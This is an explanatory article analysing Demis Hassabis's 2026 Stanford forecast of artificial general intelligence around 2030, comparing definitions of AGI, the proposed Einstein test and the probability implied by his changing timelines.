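# Demis Hassabis's forecast at Stanford that artificial general intelligence could arrive around 2030

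## What Hassabis said at Stanford in May 2026

Demis Hassabis is a British AI researcher, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and a winner of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. On 22 May 2026, Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, told an audience at Stanford Graduate School of Business that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could arrive around 2030, give or take a year. By AGI he means a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. He said that it would begin a new human era and that society had little time to prepare. He also called for regulation that could keep pace with the technology, but gave no detailed plan until an essay in July 2026.

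### From chess to protein folding

Hassabis grew up in London, reached master standard at chess at 13, and co-designed *Theme Park*, a video game that sold several million copies, at 17. He studied computer science at Cambridge, ran a games studio, then took a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London. His research there showed that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain essential to memory, had lost the ability to imagine new scenes as well as recall old ones. In the Stanford conversation, which McDowell (2026) introduced for the business school, Hassabis described all of this as training for one project he had had in mind since his teens, building AI as a tool for science.

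Hassabis founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, and Google bought it in 2014, according to Gizmodo's *Google DeepMind Boss Demis Hassabis Steps Down From CEO Role*. Its two-step business plan was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. Hassabis recalled at Stanford that the plan confused investors. By the first step he meant building AGI, and by the second he meant using it mainly for science and medicine.

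DeepMind started with games because a game has a clear score and a program can play it repeatedly at no risk. One early test was Pong, an Atari game with two bats and a ball. The program, DQN, received only the raw picture, some 20,000 pixels, and nobody told it where the ball was or what a bat did. It combined deep learning, in which a many-layered neural network finds patterns in raw data, with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to favour those that earn reward. For months (Hassabis remembered six, though it may have been two) it lost every game 21–0. DeepMind was running out of money, and Hassabis wondered whether the company had started ten or even twenty years too early. Then the program won a point, and soon it was winning games.

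The same combination led to AlphaGo, which in 2016 became the first program to beat a world champion at the board game Go, according to the biographical note in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026). AlphaGo also found strategies that human professionals had missed, and Hassabis took this as the sign that AI was ready for scientific work. He turned next to protein folding. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which explains much of what the protein does. Fifty years of laboratory work had produced about 150,000 known structures, against some 200 million known proteins. By his account, most people thought machine learning was at least ten or twenty years from solving the problem. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 solved the prediction problem in 2020, and the company then released the predicted structures for free. Hassabis and his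 colleague John Jumper shared in the Nobel Prize for this work.

This record is a good reason to listen to his forecast but a weak test of it, because Go and protein folding each had a definite measure of success and AGI has no agreed one. Hassabis also told the Stanford audience that he had not expected transformers, the neural network design behind modern chatbots, to work so well on language.

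### The conversation and its transcript

The event was part of AI@GSB, an initiative of the business school's dean that brings in speakers from AI companies and runs workshops for students. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI@GSB* lists Hassabis among the speakers. Stanford's president, Jonathan Levin, asked most of the questions, and three students asked questions near the end.

The talk took place on 22 May, judging by an article in the student newspaper, *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at "species-level transition"* (The Stanford Daily, 2026), which was published on Friday 29 May and placed the talk on "last Friday". That date also fits Levin's mention of a remark Hassabis had made "earlier this week" at a big Google event. The event was I/O, Google's annual conference for software developers, where Google's chief executive spoke on 19 May (Pichai, *I/O 2026*, 2026). A video of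 the conversation went online in early June, and the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) published a transcript on 18 June.

Speech-recognition software produced that transcript, and an editor lightly tidied it. It carries a note about possible errors and omissions. The Stanford Daily quotes Hassabis calling AI a "species-level transition" with "little margin for error", and reports a comparison with nuclear weapons and climate change, but none of this is in the transcript. The school may have cut some passages, or the reporter may have worked from imperfect notes. The transcript is the safer guide to his exact wording, except where the software clearly misheard him.

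### The passage on AGI

Three days before the Stanford talk, Hassabis had closed the I/O keynote, after more than two hours of product announcements, by saying that humanity stood in the "foothills of the singularity". In an interview a few hours after the keynote, for Semafor's *Google exec Demis Hassabis predicts we're at the foothills of the singularity*, he said that Google's team had "debated it back and forth" and that he had wanted to be authentic about what he thought. Levin raised the subject at Stanford by suggesting that Google's press office might not have been thrilled with the phrase and asking Hassabis what he had meant.

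Hassabis began by giving the line in full, saying he thought people would look back in ten years and realise that they had been standing in the foothills in 2026. The full line is more modest than the headline, since foothills are where a climb begins, and he added that a lot of work remained. He also uses "singularity" in a milder sense, to mean the era that begins when AGI arrives. In much of the older literature, it refers to machines that improve themselves at a runaway pace.

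Hassabis then said that AGI was only a few years away, which the transcript follows with "maybe like 20, 30 plus or minus a year". The transcription software has split the year 2030 into two numbers. A range of twenty to thirty years would contradict the words just before it, and a margin of one year would make no sense. An interview published four days after the talk confirms the date. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), Hassabis still broadly expects AGI around 2030, with 2029 as a possibility.

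He then called AGI an "enormous transformative technology" and said its effects would be so large that it would amount to a new human era. He gave agents as the reason he was saying this now, after thirty years of working towards AGI.

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Asked about a holiday, a chatbot only writes a reply, while an agent could search for flights, compare hotels, fill in the booking forms and go back when a date does not fit. The Stanford Daily reports that Hassabis gave a similar example of booking a week's holiday across 20 websites. He told Levin that agents had started to become really useful in people's daily work in 2026, although it was still early days. He had said much the same to Semafor on the day of the keynote, adding that coding was "starting to work properly" and that AI was speeding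 up some areas of science and mathematics. Google had just shown its coding product Antigravity 2.0 building an operating system on its own for less than $1,000.

Agents run on frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them are called frontier labs. Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, is one, and its main rivals are OpenAI and Anthropic. Hassabis knows from the inside what such a company is testing and expects to release. He told Levin that the labs could see what was still needed and were working on it. He also said he was impressed by the combination of several technologies and uses that had arrived at about the same time, sooner than he had expected, and that no single advance had changed his mind.

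Hassabis is well placed to know this, but a listener cannot check it. Researchers normally compare models using a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which every model gets a score. DeepMind used Atari games this way in its early years. A benchmark loses its value once it is saturated, meaning that the best models solve nearly all of it, and a high score does not guarantee that a model is useful in an office or a laboratory. Hassabis cited no benchmark in this passage. He was describing usefulness at work, which matters more to most people and is harder to measure.

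He ended the answer by saying that society needed to hear this because "we don't have long to prepare" and the next few years would decide a great deal. He was franker with Axios, where he agreed that some of his terms had been "a little bit provocative" and said he had chosen them partly for that reason. He wanted governments, economists and the public to feel more urgency, and described the coming year of agents as "a little bit like a practice run" for AGI. So the foothills line was partly meant to get attention, but he gave the date in plain words on both occasions, and it deserves to be treated as a forecast.

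### The rest of the conversation

Levin then raised surveys showing that Americans view AI very negatively. Hassabis said the public was right to be concerned and that he shared several of the concerns, since the same technology can be used for good or harm. He partly blamed other industry leaders. He said some were "way too certain" in their pronouncements, and he thought the public could sense ulterior motives such as raising money. (The transcript also has him calling these peers "very careful" with their communication, but a "not" seems to be missing.) His own view was that there is huge uncertainty and nothing is decided.

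Hassabis's forecast of when AGI will arrive is separate from his view of what people will do with it, and one can accept either without the other. He was fairly confident about the timing, which he had just dated to within a year or so. He was much less confident about how people would use the technology, which in his view depends on choices still to be made.

Hassabis said the industry should win people over with results. He thought there ought to be twenty AlphaFolds by now, and that companies should stop talking about curing cancer and do it. He hoped that Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that grew out of AlphaFold, would cut the time it takes to find a drug from years to months, and that cheaper discovery would then let it work without profit on diseases of poorer countries. When a student asked what AI should leave alone, he named consciousness. He doubts that present systems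 are conscious. He would prefer that developers first build AGI as a tool and use it to study consciousness, and that society decide later whether to make machines that at least seem conscious. Levin also asked him about the race between companies and the role of government, and Hassabis said he would probably present his ideas for regulation later in the year.

Hassabis advised the students to keep studying science and computing if they liked those subjects, and to learn what the new tools can do, because even the companies that make them have explored only a small part of it. He closed by saying that the future was "still to be written" and that they should not listen to anyone who said otherwise.

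### From chief executive to chair

Hassabis spoke at Stanford as the head of a company that was selling AI and competing hard to stay at the front. Eleven weeks later, on 5 August 2026, he gave up that post to become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, while continuing to lead Isomorphic Labs. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over the laboratory as senior vice president, reporting to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet. DeepMind no longer has its own chief executive, as Nolan (2026) points out in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*.

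Pichai and Hassabis gave the official explanation in two letters to staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hassabis wrote that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time for the big picture. Pichai quoted the foothills line and said the new role would let Hassabis focus fully on shaping the future of AGI.

News reports described the change less favorably. Gemini 3.5 Pro, the company's next flagship model, had missed its June launch date, and Nolan lists several senior departures, including Jumper's move to Anthropic. Company sources blamed the delay partly on low morale, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). The change may have made little difference to daily work, however. Peers wrote in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that Kavukcuoglu had already been running DeepMind day to day, and Hassabis's letter similarly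 says that the Gemini models had been in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leads "for a while".

Later in 2026, Hassabis shortened his estimate for AGI to two or three years, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026).

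## What he means by artificial general intelligence

In his July 2026 essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which contains his plan for regulation, Hassabis defines AGI as "a system that exhibits all the cognitive capabilities the brain has". In February 2026 he told an audience at the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) that his definition had not changed since he started work on the subject 20 to 30 years ago, according to the transcript in IISc's *Fireside Chat* (2026). He means "all" literally, saying "And I mean all" in an interview quoted in heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, where he also warned against using AGI as a marketing term.

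Hassabis measures machines against the brain because it is the only known general intelligence and proves that such a thing can exist. He told the IISc audience that this sets quite a high bar, since an AGI would have to be able to do everything humans can do "with this brain architecture". On this reading, the standard is the best that human brains, including Einstein's, have achieved, and an average person would fall well short of it.

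In Hassabis's view, the systems of February 2026 fell short of artificial general intelligence because they lacked true creativity, long-term planning and continual learning (acquiring lasting knowledge or skill after training). They were also inconsistent. A model could reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and still make mistakes on a fairly simple problem worded in a certain way. Hassabis calls this jagged intelligence and says a true general intelligence should not have it.

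### The brain as a Turing machine

In the Stanford conversation that McDowell introduced, Hassabis also gave his reason for thinking that a machine can match the brain. It rests on the Turing machine, an imaginary device that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. The device reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a fixed table of rules. It is very simple, yet it can carry out any calculation that a step-by-step procedure can carry out. Set out as premises, the argument is:

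1. A Turing machine can compute anything that is computable.
2. The human brain is roughly a Turing machine, so its thinking is a kind of computation.
3. AI systems are Turing machines in the same rough sense.
4. Therefore an AI system can, in principle, do whatever the brain does when it thinks.

The word "roughly" is there because the imaginary tape is endless and a brain's memory is not.

Hassabis had given a fuller version in December 2025, in a public argument with Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports both sides. LeCun said that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialised and only looks general to the people who have it. For example, he said, humans play chess badly compared with computers because they cannot hold enough possible moves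 in memory. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but said that a general one could learn anything computable "given enough time and memory (and data)". He was more struck that people had invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

LeCun was talking about what brains do well in practice, and Hassabis about what they could learn without practical limits, so both can be right. LeCun's point does little to weaken the definition, because a machine could still match the whole range of human abilities even if that range is specialised. It does more to weaken the argument from Turing machines, because limits on time, memory and data are what make AGI hard to build. The computers that ran *Theme Park* in the 1990s were also Turing machines in the rough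 sense, but nobody could have made them think like a person by waiting long enough. Knowing that a suitable program exists still leaves the problems of finding it and getting the resources to run it.

So the argument supports a claim about what is possible, and only for someone who accepts that thinking is computation. Hassabis told the IISc audience that most people would accept this. The physicist Roger Penrose, a well-known exception, has long argued that human mathematical understanding goes beyond anything a computer can do. The argument doesn't help predict when AGI will arrive, because its premises were as true in 1936 as they are in 2026 and are equally consistent with a forecast of 2030 or 2300.

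### The Einstein test

Nobody could test a system on everything that human brains can do, so Hassabis has proposed testing it for original discovery, the ability he thinks is hardest to achieve. A developer would train a model only on what people knew before a certain year, then see whether it could make a discovery that Einstein made soon afterwards. Reports give different cutoff years because Hassabis has given two.

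At IISc on 17 February 2026, he suggested a cutoff of 1911 and asked for general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. (The transcript mistakenly dates the theory to 1950 instead of 1915.) On 29 April he gave another version in an interview for *How to Build the Future* (2026), a podcast from the startup investor Y Combinator. According to the transcript in Y Combinator's *Demis Hassabis*, he set the cutoff at 1901 and asked for Einstein's 1905 work, including special relativity. In later reports, Kanchwala gives the 1911 version, while 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, gives the 1901 version and dates it to February.

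The difficulty of the task depends on the cutoff year. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and had worked out that a person in a closed room can't tell gravity from acceleration. A model with a 1911 cutoff could draw on his unfinished work on gravity, but it would still have to come up with curved spacetime and its equations. A model with a 1901 cutoff would have none of Einstein's work on relativity, but it would have the results of experiments on light that physicists were already struggling to explain.

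Hassabis has also given two accounts of what passing the test would mean. In February he called it a true test of "whether we have a full AGI system". In April he said only that a pass would put AI systems "on the verge" of inventing something truly novel. The April claim is easier to defend. A model might discover relativity and still fail at simple arithmetic, so a pass would not show that it had all the abilities of the brain. A system could also fail without being below human level in general, since almost every human would fail the test.

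Hassabis suggested in April that "maybe we should just run that test". Mentat reports that Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has run a small version of it. He took about a month to train a small model on some 22 billion words of pre-1900 writing and physics texts of the period, then gave it the experimental data of the time. The model occasionally produced the right idea, such as that light must come in disconnected pieces, but it went on to explain particles "in terms of steam engines and rivers". According to Mentat, a 2025 paper had already described a test of this kind, so Hassabis made the idea popular but did not originate it. Spektrum's *Grenzen des maschinellen Entdeckens* describes research on whether language models with only historical knowledge can retrace great discoveries.

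Hla's result is weak evidence about larger models, since a small model trained on little text does most things badly. A fair test would need a much larger model, but far less text survives from before 1901 than the internet now holds. The testers would have to keep later editions and footnotes that reveal the answer out of the training text. They would also have to decide how much to help the model, because picking out the few experiments that matter was part of what Einstein did.

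In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that present models would fail the test however well someone ran it. He divides a discovery like general relativity into a jump from experience to new premises and a chain of deductions from those premises. He accepts that a large language model could plausibly make the deductions if someone supplied Einstein's assumptions. But he argues that it could not have made the jump, because in Einstein's day there was too little data for anyone to find the theory by looking for patterns. His conclusion that the models are "structurally incapable" is a strong one to draw from a position paper built on one historical case.

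Hassabis told Y Combinator that he wants a system that could invent Go, not just find a new move in it as AlphaGo did. He would ask the system for a beautiful game that takes five minutes to learn and several lifetimes to master, but is short enough to play in an afternoon, and he would want it to come up with Go. He thinks today's systems cannot do this, but he allowed that they may not be missing anything, and that a creative enough person might get such a result out of existing tools.

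### Three other definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Hassabis's definition instead requires a system to match people in all mental abilities. A system could therefore meet the charter's definition without being able to make discoveries, if discovery is a small part of the economy. The charter's definition is stricter than his in requiring the system to work with little supervision and to do better than people rather than just match them.

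Researchers at Google DeepMind rate AI systems on separate scales for performance and generality in *Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023). A system is Emerging if it is about as good as an unskilled person, Competent if it reaches the median of skilled adults, Expert at the 90th percentile, Virtuoso at the 99th, and Superhuman if it beats everyone. It can reach any of these levels in one narrow field or across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of 2023 as Emerging AGI. Hassabis sets a single threshold for AGI, but under this scheme, whether AGI has arrived depends on which level is meant.

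Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and was one of Morris's co-authors, has since used a lower threshold. In December 2025 he said that "minimal AGI", meaning agents that can handle many human cognitive tasks, could arrive as early as 2028. A system could meet Legg's description years before it met Hassabis's, so their forecasts are compatible.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed of the rival definitions. It counts a system as AGI once its mental skills are at least as broad and as deep as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, it takes ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and a score of 100% means AGI. The tasks are often simple, such as predicting what happens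 if you drop a glass bottle on concrete, remembering the gist of a film, keeping a beat, and moving a mouse pointer accurately.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
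| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

These scores are old now, but they show the jagged profile that Hassabis describes. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. Critics have objected to adding such scores together. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that cannot retain anything new from one session to the next should be called generally intelligent, however well it scores on speed. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also criticizes the simple average. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, GPT-5 would get zero because one of its scores is zero. The objection applies much less to the definition than to scores below 100%, because a system needs full marks in everything to reach 100% under any weighting.

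Like Hassabis, Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence by cognitive ability rather than economic impact. But they set a much lower human standard. They require the skills that well-educated individuals commonly have, and explicitly rule out a "superhuman aggregate" of what all such people know between them. An ordinary graduate should do well on their tests but could not invent relativity. Their definition also leaves out independent action, which the OpenAI charter requires. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition does not settle whether it is enough for a model to succeed when prompted.

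### Three hard cases from late 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI model, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is one of three test cases for the definitions, along with two types of system: a brilliant mathematician that fails at something easy, and an expert at every desk job that has no physical skill.

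| Definition | The Riemann proof on its own | Excels at research mathematics, fails an easy task | Matches experts at a desk, has no physical skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Not AGI | Not AGI | Unclear |
| OpenAI's charter | Not AGI | AGI, if it outperforms people at most paid work | Not AGI, because it only matches them |
| *Levels of AGI* | Superhuman, but narrow | AGI, if it does well at most other mental tasks | AGI at about the Expert level, if it can learn new skills |
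| Hendrycks and colleagues | Not AGI | Not AGI, if the easy task is one of theirs | AGI, if it scores 100% |

Hassabis does not consider such a result enough. He told Y Combinator in April that solving the Riemann hypothesis would be "obviously amazing" and might be a couple of years away. But he said it would be harder still to devise a new set of problems that top mathematicians thought worth a lifetime of effort, and that nobody knew how to make a machine do that. Because he set this standard in April, it would be unfair to accuse him of moving the goalposts on this point, a charge AGI sceptics often face whenever a machine succeeds.

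A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would add no points under the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues. Mathematics counts for 10% of the score, and GPT-5 already had the full 10% in 2025, when no model was close to proving the hypothesis. This is sensible in a measure of breadth, but it means the score can stay the same while AI changes a whole field of research.

Hassabis's definition is the strictest about an AI mathematician that fails at something easy, because it allows no exceptions. The charter and *Levels of AGI* both say "most", so one odd failure would not disqualify a system. That seems more practical, and people have blind spots too. But a user may not know where the next failure will be, just as an accountant who sometimes cannot add is hard to employ, however good the rest of the work.

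The desk expert is awkward for Hassabis because his wording can go either way. The brain controls the hands, but he asks only for its "cognitive" capabilities, and most people would not count catching a ball as one. The likeliest reading is that an AGI needs no body but does need to understand how physical things behave. Hendrycks and colleagues settle the matter by leaving out motor skill and touch, on the grounds that they want to measure the mind and not its "actuators or sensors". As *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes, they drop six physical or sensory domains from a standard list of 16 human abilities. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) goes the other way and gives sensory and motor skill half the marks for generality:

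G = 0.5 × (average cognitive score) + 0.5 × (sensorimotor score)

A machine that was perfect at expert desk work but had no physical skill would score 0.5 out of 1 on the LAPITHS formula, while Hendrycks and colleagues would call it an AGI. No experiment could show which definition is right.

The result under the charter is the least stable of the four. A desk expert that became slightly better than people would qualify only if desk work made up most of the value in an economy, so the same software might be AGI in a country that relies on banking but not in one that relies on farming.

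### Who says AGI is already here

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but that users could decide whether Astra met the definition. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). OpenAI did not officially call the model AGI (Horne, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*).

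OpenAI's leaders announced the arrival of AGI and dismissed the term within a week. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes Brockman calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". AGI's arrival was once a trigger in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, but Brockman said it no longer was. According to the blog post *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had gone further on a podcast a few days earlier, calling AGI "a very poorly defined term" and an "irrelevant marketing term".

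Others have made the claim with fewer reservations. Johnson reports that four scholars at the University of California San Diego, from philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science, concluded that current language models already are AGI "by reasonable standards". The university's account also mentions a separate result from March 2025 on the Turing test, which checks whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation and is unrelated to Turing machines. Judges took the model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said on a podcast on 6 September that he thought AGI was here now, as 程 reports, but he added that the chance of thousands of agents building a company like Nvidia by themselves was still zero. By Hassabis's definition, a system that cannot do this is not AGI, because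 human brains did build Nvidia.

Much of this disagreement is about the definition of AGI. Hassabis said in January 2026 that the systems of the time were "nowhere near" AGI, according to Fortune (2026). The San Diego scholars could agree with him about every task those systems failed and still call them AGI. Standards also change as people get used to the machines. Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead the Gemini programme at Google DeepMind, said he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years ago, The Decoder reports. He does not call them AGI now because they cannot yet learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs.

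Some of the disagreement is about what will happen, not just what the term means. LeCun thinks that language models alone will never reach human-level intelligence, while Hassabis told Y Combinator he was pretty sure that today's main techniques would be part of the final design. One of them will eventually turn out to be wrong. Companies also have an interest in the definition they choose. OpenAI can announce a historic success if the definition is loose, while Google DeepMind can say that the race is still open if it is strict.

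### Superintelligence and consciousness

Superintelligence is a stronger condition than AGI, since it means a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. The gap between the two depends on the definition of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as having the abilities of one well-educated adult, which leaves a wide gap. The gap is much narrower under Hassabis's definition, because a system that could do physics like Einstein, and everything else as well as human brains have ever done it, would already be more capable than any person who has lived, even if it did not surpass the best specialist in any one field.

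People often treat AGI and superintelligence as the same thing when they compare forecasts. In 程's list of predictions, Elon Musk expects AI to overtake the smartest humans in 2026 or 2027, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks superintelligence may take another five to ten years. Neither forecast is directly comparable with Hassabis's date, which is for AGI.

Hassabis said at Stanford that intelligence and consciousness are "dissociable", meaning that a system can be intelligent without being conscious. He therefore proposes building AGI as a tool first and letting society decide later whether to build machines that seem conscious, which he called "the second Rubicon". Between those two steps, he wants researchers to define consciousness rigorously and test machines against that definition.

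This plan is hard to reconcile with his own argument about Turing machines. If the brain is a kind of computer, and consciousness is something the brain does, then consciousness may come from computation too. Many philosophers hold a view like this, called functionalism. A developer who reproduced all the brain's cognitive capabilities might then reproduce consciousness without intending to. Some of those capabilities, such as noticing one's own mistakes or imagining oneself in the future, seem closely tied to consciousness. Hassabis also says that consciousness has no rigorous definition yet, so nobody could check whether the tools had become conscious.

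He could reply that two systems can do the same thing in different ways. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue played chess as well as Garry Kasparov by searching through huge numbers of moves, and few people think it felt anything. An AGI might match human abilities in some equally alien way. That is a good reason to think intelligence without consciousness is possible, but it doesn't mean developers can choose it. They can decide whether a chatbot talks as if it had feelings, but they may not be able to decide whether it has them, because they train these systems and do not design their inner workings line by line.

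## What “around 2030, plus or minus a year” claims

The Stanford forecast gives a window of three calendar years, 2029 to 2031, and no probability. Two days earlier, Hassabis had told Mike Allen, a co-founder of Axios, in an onstage interview that AGI would come "around 2030, plus or minus" (Blizine, 2026). Business Chief's *AGI Could Be Ready by 2030, Says Google DeepMind CEO* quotes the Stanford sentence without the transcription error, as "maybe like 2030 plus or minus a year".

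That headline's "by 2030" is a different claim. Someone who expects AGI around 2030, give or take a year, thinks it could easily come in 2031, and would not be wrong if it did.

A margin of error means little unless readers know how often the truth should fall inside it. Pollsters usually use 95%, but there is no convention for a date given in conversation. Hassabis could have meant that he would be astonished if AGI arrived outside the window, or only that those three years were more likely than any other three-year period. His "maybe like" suggests something closer to the second.

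He also did not say whether he meant the date when a laboratory has a working system, when it releases one, or when other researchers agree that the system has every cognitive capability of the brain. Release could come months after the system works, and agreement might take much longer. OpenAI's president was already claiming AGI in September 2026. Under Hassabis's strict definition, the argument over whether AGI had arrived could easily last longer than the one-year margin.

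### The odds he has given elsewhere

Hassabis has given a probability for his forecast at other times. At Davos in January 2026, the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, reminded him that a year earlier he had given a 50% chance of a system with all human cognitive capabilities by the end of the decade. He replied that he was "still on the same kind of timeline", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. In another 2026 interview, with the computer scientist Wendy Hall, he said "around four or five years... so around 2030" and put the odds at 50%, according to the newsletter The AI Corner. Hall rejected the timeline on stage.

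A 50% chance by 2030 sets only the middle of a forecast, so someone could hold that view and still think 2045 quite possible. The Stanford sentence gives a range of plus or minus a year but no odds. Even with both statements, a listener cannot work out how likely Hassabis thinks AGI is to arrive between 2029 and 2031.

He came closest to filling that gap in April 2026, when he said on the podcast 20VC that there was a "very good chance" of AGI within five years, or by April 2031. He also said he had a probability distribution for the timing, but he did not give it. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* also reported the "very good chance" remark. The phrase presumably means well above half, so he seems to have thought a long delay unlikely, but people use it for anything from 65% to 95%.

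### A worked example

The numbers that follow are illustrative, and Hassabis has not endorsed them. Suppose his forecast was a normal distribution, or bell-shaped curve, centred on the middle of 2030. He didn't give its standard deviation, which measures how spread out the curve is, but we can calculate it from what "plus or minus a year" might mean. In any normal distribution, 90% of the probability lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre, and 50% lies within 0.674. So if "plus or minus a year" was a 90% range, the standard deviation is 1 ÷ 1.645, or about 0.6 years. If it was a 50% range, the standard deviation is 1 ÷ 0.674, or about 1.5 years.

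In October 2026 Hassabis gave a new estimate of two to three years. Counted from that month, the midpoint is about April 2029, 1.2 years before mid-2030.

| | "Plus or minus a year" as a 90% range | "Plus or minus a year" as a 50% range |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.6 years | 1.5 years |
| Chance of AGI before 2030 begins | 21% | 37% |
| Chance of AGI after mid-2031 | 5% | 25% |
| Chance of AGI before April 2029 | 2% | 21% |
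| Size of the October shift | 2.0 standard deviations | 0.8 standard deviations |

If "plus or minus a year" covers 90% of the probability, Hassabis's forecast in May implied about one chance in forty that AGI would arrive before April 2029. If it covers 50%, the chance was about one in five. Five months later, he made April 2029 the middle of his forecast.

A careful forecaster does change their mind, but there is a limit to how much they should expect to. If the forecasts are well calibrated, the uncertainty at the start has to cover both the uncertainty that remains later and the changes of mind in between:

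variance in May = expected variance in October + variance of the shift

Variance is the standard deviation squared. The October range is half a year either side of its centre. If it was also a 90% range, its standard deviation is about 0.3 years, and the formula gives the shift a variance of 0.37 − 0.09 = 0.28, or a standard deviation of about 0.53 years. A move of 1.2 years is then 2.3 standard deviations, and a move at least that large should happen about once in 45 times. If both were 50% ranges, the same calculation puts the move at 0.9 standard deviations, which would be an ordinary change of mind.

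So either unusually strong news came out in the months between, or the margin he gave at Stanford was looser than it sounded. The second explanation fits his conversational wording, and it means people planning around his date should also take seriously the years before and after the window.

The bell curve understates the chance of a long delay, because it is symmetrical and technical projects run very late more often than very early. If AGI needs a breakthrough that nobody has made yet, it could arrive a decade late, and a delay that long has almost no probability under even the wider of the two curves.

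### His forecasts since 2010

| Date | Occasion | What he said | In calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Founding of DeepMind | About 20 years | About 2030 |
| May 2023 | Wall Street Journal conference | "Just a few years, maybe within a decade" | By 2033 |
| 2025 | Various interviews | Five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 |
| 2025 | Conversation in Paris, as recalled at Davos | 50% by the end of the decade | Even odds by about 2030 |
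| January 2026 | Davos | "Same kind of timeline" | Even odds by about 2030 |
| April 2026 | 20VC podcast | "Very good chance" within five years | By April 2031 |
| May 2026 | Axios interview | Around 2030, with 2029 possible | 2029 or 2030 |
| 22 May 2026 | Stanford | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029 to 2031 |
| Mid-2026 | Semafor interview | Two to five years | Mid-2028 to mid-2031 |
| 14 July 2026 | Essay on regulation | "Only a few short years away" | No year given |
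| 2026, month unclear | Interview with Wendy Hall | Four or five years, at 50% | Even odds by about 2030 |
| October 2026 | Wall Street Journal interview | Two to three years | October 2028 to October 2029 |

The entry for 2010 is his own recollection. On the April podcast, he said that Shane Legg used to write blog posts predicting when AGI would come by extrapolating the growth of computing power and the progress of algorithms. He said the two of them had estimated it would take roughly 20 years. He added that the posts were still online, and he thought the field was "pretty much on track".

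The 2023 remark, reported in *CEO of Google’s DeepMind says we could be ‘just a few years’* (Bove, 2023), covers everything from about 2026 to 2033, which makes it almost too broad to be wrong. In the same answer, Hassabis said he expected "very capable, very general systems" within a few years and thought progress might accelerate. Those two predictions have held up better than most from that year.

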